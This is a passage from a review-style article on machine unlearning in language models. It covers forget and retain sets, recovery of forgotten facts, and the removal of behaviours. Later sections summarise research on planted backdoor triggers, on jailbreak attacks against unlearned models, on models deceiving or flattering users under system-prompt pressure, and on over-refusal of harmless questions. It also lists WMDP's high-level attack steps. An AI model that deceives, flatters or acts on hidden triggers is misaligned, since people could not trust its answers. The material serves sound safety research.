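where $C$ ranges over all sets that contain at least one fact from every path. In the family example, removing the sisters fact costs 0.90. Any cut without it must include "Leo's mother is Dora" and a fact about Max, which costs at least 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65. The minimum cut is therefore the sisters fact, even though both facts about Max are cheaper. Using confidence as the cost assumes that the facts a model is surest of are the ones most worth keeping, which may not be what the requester thinks.

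The experiments used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are much larger than the models in most unlearning research. The targets were 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that each model already knew, chosen because they had the most supporting paths. The forgetting score gives a path 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, the path's score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. Locality is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer doesn't change. The table shows results for NPO with a retain loss.

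| Forget set | Qwen: size | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: locality | Gemma: size | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

The minimum cut avoids most of the damage from removing everything, but uses more than twice as many examples as the targets alone. To check whether size explains the gain, the researchers enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples and trained both versions for five passes. The table shows DUMIC's scores minus those of the enlarged set.

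| Method | Difference in forgetting | Difference in locality |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | +0.055 | −0.112 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | +0.065 | −0.082 |
| NPO | +0.033 | −0.093 |
| NPO with retain loss | +0.167 | −0.033 |
| SimNPO | +0.036 | −0.037 |

DUMIC has the higher forgetting score in every row, so choosing the right facts does matter. NPO with a retain loss is the only method for which forgetting rose by more than locality fell. Its forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883, while locality fell from 0.924 to 0.891. Even here, size accounted for about half of the original gain.

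The forgetting score also favours DUMIC, because it measures how much the model forgets supporting facts, which DUMIC directly trains it to do. The score doesn't test whether the model can still answer the target question, either directly or by reasoning. With 200 targets instead of 100, the average forgetting score across the five methods fell from 0.92 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more of the paths.

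### Longer conversations

Users often ask a chatbot to think again. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested such requests after unlearning WMDP's biology texts. In one test, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and asked for a new one. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

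| Model | First answer | After "reconsider" | After hearing that a wrong answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 59.2% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 69.7% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 31.9% |

A model that guesses, then guesses again among the other three options, would reach 50%, so the last column is less dramatic than it looks. The middle column is better evidence because the request to reconsider contains no information about the answer. The effect was much weaker on Zephyr-7B, where NPO's accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.1%.

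Several models had almost identical first-round scores of about 24.9%. That would happen if they had learned to pick the same letter every time, in which case any nudge away from that letter could reveal retained knowledge. RMU resisted both prompts, but partly because it seldom changed its answer, switching in only 18% of cases when told it was wrong. With stronger unlearning, the other methods also seldom changed their answers.

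An ordinary conversation before the test question could also bring back forgotten knowledge. With the Llama models, this happened even when the earlier questions were about sociology and in a different format. People who deliberately try to recover the knowledge with crafted prompts or further training often get back more than ordinary users do.

### Other languages

There is little evidence on other languages. The clearest case is the Harry Potter facts that came back in Russian. RWKU includes questions in French but combines their score with those of eight other kinds of adversarial prompt. Thaker and colleagues deliberately used only English, and DUMIC's facts come from the English editions of the novels.

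If a Hungarian newspaper wrote about Ines Varga and the engineers train only against English sentences, the model may still answer questions about her in Hungarian. An answer in another language may also use different tokens, especially in another script, so a method that suppresses particular tokens may miss it. A company could easily check for this by translating its test questions.

### Why forgetting spreads in some cases

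Forgetting seems to spread further when a method disturbs how the model represents a subject than when it lowers the probability of particular answers. RMU's effect persisted on a second attempt at the question, but it also reached algebra questions that merely mentioned a virus. With the answer-based methods, forgetting did not spread far enough. Wang, Jing and colleagues found that models unlearned with existing methods still held the target facts in their middle layers, so differently worded prompts could still retrieve them.

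How much of the model the training can change also matters. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used gradient ascent on the 100 targets and let it change all of Qwen's weights, the forgetting score was 0.80, so most supporting paths broke even though the forget set contained no supporting facts. When they trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), the score was 0.11. The two runs also used different learning rates, so the type of training may not explain the whole gap.

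Which facts a model forgets together also tends to depend on how it learned them. In the invented families, unlearning one relationship damaged the model's knowledge of other relationships more than its knowledge of birthplaces and jobs. Facts that a model learned in one paragraph disappeared together, while facts about TOFU's fictitious authors that were left out of the forget set, which the model had learned as separate questions, mostly survived at least as well as facts about unrelated people.

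Gradient overlap, which explained the damage from mismatched forget sets, may also explain these results. The gradient for a reworded question with the same answer probably overlaps a lot with the gradient for the original, while the gradient for a multiple-choice letter or an answer in Cyrillic script probably overlaps less. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap for paraphrases, implied facts and translations before unlearning, then checking whether it predicts what the model loses.

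## How does the retain set decide where forgetting stops?

After unlearning, a model can still answer a reworded version of a question it was meant to forget, yet fail an algebra question that mentions a virus. The forget set alone can't prevent the second error, because it contains only examples to forget. The retain set supplies examples that the model should still handle correctly. For inputs that neither set covers, the result depends on how the model generalises.

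### One forget set, several targets

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering two questions about Stephen King: when he was born, and which of his novels features a killer clown called Pennywise. The forget loss falls equally far if the model stops answering questions about King, about novelists, or about anyone's date of birth. Retain questions add a penalty for some of these outcomes.

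| What the model might learn to withhold | Retain question that penalises this |
|---|---|
| Facts about novelists | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? |
| Answers to "When was X born?" | When was Nelson Mandela born? |
| Facts about the space around King, such as films of his books | Who plays Jack Torrance in *The Shining*? |

Moving one question from the forget set to the retain set changes the target. If the request covers only King's date of birth, the Pennywise question belongs in the retain set. A question about Ines Varga's job belongs there too, since she wants the model to keep that fact.

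Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". They call unlearning an asymmetric problem. The facts to forget are few, but the model has to forget each one in every wording. The knowledge to keep is everything else the model has learned. Nobody can list all of it, so both the training data and the test can only sample it.

### Marking the boundary in SUITE

SUITE, a dataset by Peleg and colleagues, has four targets of 25 facts each: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact, and reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, leave out the topic's name, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question has 15 variants,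 and different language models wrote the training and test versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any question.

The retain questions surround the target on several sides:

- Semantic neighbours come in 16 tiers of increasing distance. The closest tier for Challenger covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and later tiers move on to the Columbia disaster and other accidents. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.
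- Syntactic neighbours have the form of a forget question but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.
- Lexical neighbours reuse a word from the target in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific.
- General questions cover unrelated facts.

The researchers tested whether this detail matters by making a reduced training set, modelled on an earlier benchmark, with only direct forget questions and semantic retain questions. They unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each set and ran the full SUITE test. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, and PDU treats retention as a constraint during forgetting. All figures are percentages.

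| Method | Target facts revealed: reduced set | Target facts revealed: SUITE | Retain questions answered: reduced set | Retain questions answered: SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
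| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Gradient ascent improved most in retention, where its score nearly doubled. NPO improved only in forgetting, and its retain score dipped slightly. RMU did not make the model forget the topic, since reverse questions still elicited 96% of the facts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retain set, because SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget set. Those questions probably explain most of the improvement in forgetting. With NPO, the share of facts that reverse questions revealed fell from 92% to 0%. Peleg and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its results on this same topic, which may favour the SUITE runs. The added questions are less of a problem for the retain columns, since they alone would hardly help a model remember other things.

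Unlearning with the reduced set damaged knowledge close to the target. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself, but after unlearning every method scored between 0% and 16%. Unlearning also affected questions that only shared a word with the target. All the unlearned models except JensUn++ gave wrong or garbled answers when asked which letter of the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. RMU had partly unlearned a spelling, since it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word.

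### JensUn++

Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." It also trains the model to switch to the refusal after the first few words of the true answer, so a user can't get the rest by supplying the beginning. On retain questions, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. It rescales the forget loss during training so that neither it nor the retain loss dominates. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so the form doesn't indicate which one to refuse.

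When the researchers unlearned all four topics one after another from the same 3-billion-parameter model, the share of target facts revealed fell from 95% to 3%, while the share of retain questions answered fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. JensUn++ never responded to forget questions with gibberish, whereas JensUn did 77% of the time. The share answered still fell most for questions about the nearest facts, from 44.0% to 38.7%, and the other methods did much worse on them.

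If the aim is to match the retrained reference, a refusal does not match, because the reference would invent an answer instead. Hu and colleagues point out that the refusal may also leak information about what the developer removed.

### Questions of the same shape

Developers have usually picked retain examples by subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether sentence structure matters more. Their main forget set had 150 questions about ten famous people, and they compared three sets of neighbours:

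- 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's page;
- 150 questions about people in the same profession;
- 212 questions with the structure of the forget questions but about unrelated people.

To find questions of similar structure, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and compared what was left:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}.$$

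Here $s'$ is the masked question, $|s'|$ is its length, and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Two questions count as similar if they score 0.75 or above. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits over 17 characters, which gives a score of about 0.88. Questions in the other two sets had to score 0.4 or below against the forget questions.

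They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget the ten people without using any retain data, and tuned every method to forget roughly the same amount. Usefulness is an average of four measures, including how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one and the probability the model gives the right answer. The table gives the relative loss of usefulness on each set.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar structure |
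|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Similar questions lost the most with every method, though the gap was small for refusal training. But the cause may not be structure itself, since questions with the same structure usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, the gap remained. With gradient ascent, the similar set lost 56% and a set of differently structured questions lost 49%. If wording alone caused the gap, rewording should have closed it.

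The result also didn't carry over to TOFU, at least in the detailed scores. Chang and Lee say that scores fell more on similar questions there too, but their figures for gradient ascent show a 35% loss on similar questions and a 42% loss on questions about the other authors. NPO's losses were equal, and the other two methods also did less damage to the similar questions. Each TOFU set has only 34 questions, so these differences are weak evidence in either direction.

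They next used each neighbour set in turn as retain data, with two kinds of retain loss. The table shows scores averaged over the four methods and, where there was retain data, over both losses. The original model scored 0.71, 0.73 and 0.77 on the three tests.

| Retain data | Test: linked people | Test: same profession | Test: similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
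| Linked people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Similar structure | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Similar questions were the best retain data on all three tests. The gain on the last test may be inflated, because Chang and Lee used the same sets for training and testing. The gains on the other two tests are fairer evidence but modest. More surprisingly, questions about people in the same profession, a common choice of retain data, did no better on average than no retain data. None of the retain sets came close to restoring the original scores.

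### Drawing more often on the nearest examples

A developer can also let the model's own representations determine which neighbours need protection. *What Should LLMs Forget* measured how far each retain question lay from the forget set inside the model and found that the closest ones lost most. *GONE* (2026) reports the same pattern for related facts. The first paper's remedy is to draw the closest questions more often during training, with weight

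$$w(x')=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x')}{\lceil\alpha\,|\mathcal{D}_r|\rceil}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{rank}(x')$ is a question's place in order of closeness, $\alpha$ is the share of the retain set that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ is the largest extra weight. With 1,000 retain questions, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=2$, the 50th closest gets a weight of 2.5 and the 300th a weight of 1.

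On RWKU, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The overall score on the target hardly changed, but it averages three tests whose scores moved in different directions. With the first algorithm, recall of the target on direct questions fell from 17.7 to 13.5, while recall under adversarial prompts rose from 26.8 to 32.5. With the second, adversarial recall rose from 31.5 to 34.0. The extra protection may have left some of the target knowledge recoverable through indirect prompts.

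Some loss among neighbours is legitimate, because retraining without the forget set would also cause it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts damage as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it. Neither SUITE nor Chang and Lee's data on real people includes a retrained model, so we can't tell from their figures which losses retraining would also have caused.

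### Questions on both sides of the line

Some questions don't belong clearly to either the forget set or the retain set. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The treatment is ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. Most benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing forget and retain questions from distant subjects, which makes it easy for a method to look precise.

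Testing a model on subjects far from the forget set can miss damage that appears when a prompt combines them with the forgotten material. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The RMU-unlearned model scored 56.4% on MMLU alone and 29.4% with the hazardous question in front, not far above guessing. In another example, it could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it wrote nonsense when the question followed a preface about biosecurity review.

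Their explanation is that RMU pushes the activations for forget texts away from where they were without controlling where they end up. Later layers then receive signals unlike any they learned to process, and the same happens with a harmless question that touches the forgotten subject. RA² instead pulls these activations towards the nearest ones that retain texts produce, so the retain set determines where they end up as well as supplying the examples to protect. RA² kept MMLU at 56.6%, and at 43.0% with the hazardous question in front, which roughly halved the drop.

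### General text or close neighbours?

The simplest retain set is general text, such as the WikiText passages in CleanSlate. It can be chosen without knowing the target and protects general ability fairly well, but it does little to protect knowledge closely related to the target. Ma and colleagues used trivia questions about the world as their retain set, which may be why refusal training badly damaged the model's answers about other invented authors while its general score stayed high. Unlearning one set of songs in CleanSlate similarly suppressed others.

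Retain data about close neighbours of the forget targets takes more work to collect. *Opt-Out* uses 144 neighbouring entities for its 20 target entities, and has 90,954 retain samples and 15,651 forget samples. *CURaTE* (2026) proposes a method that uses no retain set, partly because gathering one delays the response to each unlearning request.

Neighbours can also protect part of the target, because the retain loss strengthens whatever shares weights with its examples, and the facts nearest the target share the most weights with it. Relearning experiments give some idea of the risk. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones was 0.29. It rose to 0.49 when Hu and colleagues then trained the model on paragraphs about Harry that didn't contain the answers, but stayed at 0.29 when they used meaningless placeholder text. *Rethinking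 Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recovery mainly to similar sentence structure rather than a shared topic. If that is right, the questions that Chang and Lee found best for protecting other knowledge could also be good at bringing the target back. Their experiment can't test this, because they tuned every run to forget about equally.

The weight on the retain loss matters as well. Peleg and colleagues varied it for gradient ascent on the Challenger topic.

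| Weight on the retain loss | Target facts revealed | Retain questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 60% | 47.4% |

Raising the weight from 2 to 5 improved the score on the retain questions by about two points but brought back more than half of the target facts. The first row doesn't fit a simple trade-off, in which the lightest weight would have led to the most forgetting. A setting that worked for one topic may not work for the next.

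If the target is Ines Varga's address, the most useful retain questions would be about where she works and where other people in the town live. Each question needs checking against the target because, for example, a question about her brother's address would also preserve hers if they share a house. The questions about other residents also raise a privacy problem, because a retain loss computed on true answers would train the model to reproduce their addresses. A loss that only holds the model to its original predictions avoids teaching it anything new, but it still preserves whatever the model had already learned about the neighbours, who never asked for their details to be kept.

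## Can a behaviour be unlearned in the same way as a fact?

An engineer can write down a fact such as Ines Varga's address, collect different wordings of it and check whether the model still reveals it. Developers also want to remove behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests, flattering users or writing odd answers whenever a hidden phrase appears in the prompt. A behaviour can appear in answers to any number of questions, so nobody can list every instance. The forget set instead holds examples, each pairing a prompt that triggers the behaviour with the kind of answer the model should stop giving. These examples needn't come from the training data, because they represent a general pattern.

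### Harmful answers as forget data

An early method of this kind came from Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. Their forget data consisted of harmful questions with harmful answers from a public safety dataset. The training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\epsilon_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}+\epsilon_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}+\epsilon_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}.$$

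- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}$ is gradient ascent on the harmful answer.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$ trains the model to reply to the harmful question with a random answer taken from an unrelated question.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$ penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary questions.

The random answer makes no sense as a reply, but it is grammatical, so training on it should help preserve the model's ability to write.

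The forget loss was a poor measure of progress. It had risen sharply after about 200 training batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about batch 1,000.

Unlearning cut Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 51.5% to 3% on harmful questions held out of training, but most of the new replies were blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they had no examples of good answers and thought a developer with little money should first stop the bad ones. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, 7.5% of answers to unseen harmful questions were harmful after the usual training on human preferences (RLHF). Gradient ascent combined with the loss on ordinary questions reduced this to 3%, in about 2% of RLHF's computing time, but an empty reply counts as a success in this comparison. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also objects that the method needs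 many training epochs.

### A hundred questions and a wide spread

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that forgetting a behaviour can spread. They randomly split 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, training on 100 and testing on the other 100. They paired each training request with a harmful answer and a refusal, and added 1,000 ordinary conversations as a retain set. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines the NPO loss on the harmful answer, a loss that teaches the refusal, and a retain loss.

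The table gives the share of unseen requests that produced a harmful answer. Jailbreak prompts get around a model's training to refuse, and none appeared in the training data. The last column uses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The DPO results use a setting that pushes the refusal and the harmful answer far apart.

| Model | Training | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | Automatically refined jailbreaks (PAIR) | Harmless questions refused |
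|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 34.0% | 27.3% | 65.0% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0% | 0.4% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Safe Unlearning | 1.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 25.0% | 67.8% | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal training | 17.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
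| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 29.6% |

Results on the 100 training requests were about the same, so the effect hardly depended on whether the model had seen the request. The starting rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers first fine-tuned the undefended models on the ordinary conversations, which can weaken existing safety training. Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse nearly 30% of the harmless questions. A later defence, *JPU* (2026), reports lower rates than Safe Unlearning under nearly all the attacks tested.

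Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread a ripple effect and attribute it to similarities among harmful answers. A jailbreak prompt can make a request look so different that a model trained to refuse such requests may not recognise it, but the answers stay similar. Inside the model, harmful answers to different requests form a cluster separate from harmless answers. They also share steps and stock openings, such as "Here's a plan". For one unseen harmful request, unlearning cut the probability of opening with "Here" from 0.23 to about $10^{-11}$. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, it only fell from 0.934 to 0.928, so the model had learned to avoid the opening in a particular kind of context.

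### Why facts behave differently

When a model is trained to forget a fact, the forgetting often doesn't extend to a reworded question about it, let alone to another fact. Unlearning a behaviour may generalise further, partly because the gradients for different examples overlap more. Varga's address and her doctor's name have no words in common and need not share much inside the model. Two harmful answers can share an opening, a format and the processing that leads the model to comply, so training against one also trains against the other.

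The tests also differ, because a model fails a strict test of factual forgetting if the fact can be extracted in any way, but passes the Safe Unlearning test if it doesn't write a harmful answer, even if it still has all the information. In a separate check, Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions that drew on related knowledge, such as how cash machines work. The unlearned Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and the unlearned Mistral to 99%. They fairly present this as a sign that harmless knowledge survived. It also suggests that the models lost a way of responding more than they lost information.

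Some of the spread may come from a shortcut. Yao and colleagues also tried to unlearn false answers to factual questions, and Llama 2's rate of false answers on unseen questions fell from 45.5% to 8.5%. It is hard to see how unlearning one false answer could correct another. They explain that the forget questions were deliberately misleading and the ordinary ones straightforward, so the model only had to tell the two kinds apart and stop answering the misleading ones. They also found that if the forget data consists of questions and the ordinary data of book text, the model can learn to respond to the format alone. A test drawn from the same dataset as the forget set can't detect either shortcut.

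The ripple effect is weaker where harmful answers have less in common. Safe Unlearning often failed on requests for persuasive articles with false claims about history, because such claims can be invented in so many ways. It also struggled with biased judgements that contain no openly harmful statement, and with requests whose harm depends on the user's purpose. The spread of unlearning can also do damage. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning refusals in one area also reduced refusals in others, especially areas that the model represented similarly.

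### Removing a planted trigger

A hidden trigger is easier to study than harmfulness because researchers can plant it themselves. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) added trigger phrases to about a tenth of the instructions in a dataset and replaced their answers with irrelevant science fiction. Llama 3 8B learned to write science fiction whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour using only 10 to 80 of the 799 planted examples, plus 120 clean ones.

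RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the planted examples with ordinary training on the clean ones, and gives each example its own weight. It estimates how strongly training on one example affects the model's loss on another. In the basic form of its score, a planted example counts for more if it strongly affects other planted examples and for less if it affects clean ones:

$$S_f=\alpha\,\mathrm{FF}-\beta\,\mathrm{FR}.$$

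$\mathrm{FF}$ and $\mathrm{FR}$ are the example's average estimated effects on the forget and retain sets, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their importance. The method computes the weights once, before unlearning starts.

The table shows how often a trigger still produced science fiction, according to a keyword detector. The held-out triggers are variants that never appeared in training but belong to the same families.

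| Planted examples used | Equal weights, trained triggers | RapidUn, trained triggers | RapidUn, held-out triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 84.4% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 24% | 15% |
| 20 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 40 | 25% | 15% | 9.7% |
| 80 | 19% | 13% | 7.8% |
| Retrained reference | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Unlearning with ten examples, just over 1% of those planted, removed most of the behaviour. The reference model never trained on the science fiction, so its 5% is probably mostly false alarms by the detector. Even with 80 examples, RapidUn was about eight points above that level on the trained triggers. The weights helped most when there were few examples.

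Training on clean examples alone didn't help, leaving the rate at 86%. However, the experiment didn't include the most obvious corrective training, which would pair triggered prompts with their proper answers.

On a larger collection of 57,000 instructions, RapidUn fell much further short of retraining. It took 0.13 hours, compared with 10 for retraining, but lowered the trigger's success rate by only 29 percentage points, compared with 96.7. Zhao and colleagues call the suppression "competitive", which these figures don't support, but they do say that their results don't establish certified deletion or equivalence to retraining.

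### Deception and flattery

Some behaviours are wrong only in certain situations. A model may answer a factual question correctly when asked neutrally, then agree with a user's wrong answer because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to please the user. Removing the fact would make things worse, since the model would lose the correct answer too. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, therefore try to remove the model's tendency to deceive in such situations while keeping its knowledge.

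They ask the same question $x$ in a context that encourages deception, $c^+$, and in a neutral one, $c^-$. Their forget set contains only the cases in which the model tells the truth in the neutral context and contradicts it under pressure. The model's own answers therefore mark the behaviour, and the goal is

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c^+)=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c^-),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the unlearned one. Under pressure, the new model should answer as the old one did without it.

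They tested this on two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, using 500 training examples for each. The table shows how often the models gave deceptive answers to new questions, and how many of 30 harmless secrets, such as a planned surprise, they kept when told to.

| Method | Deceptive answers, R1 | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Secrets kept, R1 | Secrets kept, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
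| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Training towards the neutral answer | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT, their own method | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

NPO doesn't specify a replacement for the deceptive answer. Of the 25 QwQ answers the researchers checked, 20 no longer made the false claim but still flattered the user, for instance by saying that the user's intuition was very close to the truth.

Training towards the neutral answer removed the deception but also taught the models to ignore their system prompts. QwQ's compliance with the harmless instruction "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%, while its scores on maths and general knowledge didn't fall. PACT adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also uses a retain set of legitimate system-prompt tasks, including keeping secrets and adopting personas.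 Neither the passage nor the retain set was enough alone.

Most of the training examples concerned flattery, but training towards the neutral answer also reduced lying about facts under pressure from an assigned persona, from 44% to 21% on one model and from 35% to 18% on the other. Like forgotten facts, the deception returned after a little further training.

### Unlearning or safety training?

Critics can fairly say that much of this work is ordinary safety training under another name. Most of it fails the strict definition of Yoon and colleagues, which relies on a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. A developer can build that reference for a planted trigger, but no specific set of documents makes a model comply with harmful requests. That compliance probably comes from a general habit of following instructions and knowledge from many sources. Yao and colleagues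 explicitly give up the retrained model as their goal and describe unlearning as "an alignment technique".

Unlearning and safety training also use overlapping methods. Safe Unlearning contains a refusal loss, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues count DPO, a standard safety method, as unlearning if its settings make harmful answers unlikely enough. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) includes fine-tuning on safe answers among its unlearning baselines.

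Defenders reply that refusal training shows the model what to say when it recognises a bad request, while unlearning penalises the bad answer, whatever request led to it. The jailbreak results support this, because refusal training on the same 100 requests protected both models much less than Safe Unlearning did. But DPO did about as well as Safe Unlearning on most attacks. The advantage seems to come from penalising harmful answers strongly, which a developer can do whether or not the method is called unlearning.

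Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further in *SafeLLM*, claiming "irreversible forgetting" and stronger protection than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The deception that Tang and Khanna removed came back easily, so a claim of irreversibility needs evidence from people who have tried hard to reverse the forgetting.

Refusal is also more desirable when the target is a behaviour than when it is a fact. A refusal to discuss Ines Varga can reveal that the company removed something, but when someone asks for help with a crime, a clear refusal is the best result and preferable to a blank answer. Yao and colleagues showed that a developer can get refusals instead of blanks. When they replaced the random answers with a fixed refusal, OPT-1.3B gave harmful answers to only 3% of unseen harmful questions, the same as with gradient ascent and no refusal.

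The word "unlearned" matters most when someone takes it to mean that the model has lost the ability. None of the experiments on harmful requests shows such a loss, and the results on harmless questions about related knowledge suggest that the ability remains. For insults, the difference between losing the ability and not using it matters little, because any model that can write can write an insult, and a developer can only try to stop it from doing so. Dangerous technical knowledge is itself the risk, and a model that has only stopped offering it may still reveal it when asked in another way.

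## How is hazardous knowledge turned into a training target?

A company can collect insults to train its model to stop writing them, but a collection of the knowledge behind a biological weapon would itself be a hazard. The target also has no clear boundary, because what would help someone build a weapon depends on what they already know and what equipment they have. Vaccine researchers, doctors and people who defend computer networks also use much of this knowledge in their everyday work. Developers therefore train on less dangerous material and hope that it is close enough to the target.

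Researchers usually use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions for testing and collections of texts for unlearning. Wang and colleagues still used its texts as their forget set in 2026, for a method that reverses the activations behind an answer.

### From threat models to questions

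WMDP starts from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. Experts then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer during those steps. Each question has four options, and at least two experts from different organisations checked it.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the threat model | Choose an agent; design, build and test it; release it | Scout a target; find a weakness and write code to exploit it; break in; keep access | Obtain materials; make and purify a substance; transport it; use it |
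| Questions | 1,273 | 1,987 | 408 |
| Forget corpus | Research papers | Passages from GitHub | None |
| Retain corpus | General biology papers | Passages on ordinary computing | None |

The benchmark's questions don't cover the steps evenly. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code that exploits them, and only 20 concern scouting a target. Li and colleagues emphasized finding and exploiting weaknesses because it is often the hardest stage and a language model might help most with it. In biology, they have question categories for choosing, building and testing an agent, but none specifically for designing one. They deliberately added little about release. The benchmark is thinner at some steps because the material was too sensitive to publish.

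The 3,668 questions cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. That figure covers the questions and not the forget corpora.

### Stand-ins for what nobody can publish

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red hazard levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as school biology. Red is material that would directly help an attacker, such as instructions for a weapon. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and software reverse engineering. WMDP tests only yellow knowledge, which Li and colleagues plan to remove in order to reduce the red hazard.

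The experts chose yellow questions that are linked to red knowledge in one of three ways. Some cover a precursor, which an attacker would need to learn first. Others cover a neighbour, a topic close to the dangerous one, and the rest cover a component, one of several parts that a weapon requires. Because many components also have harmless uses, the experts favoured those that are mainly useful to attackers. They left out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety rules.

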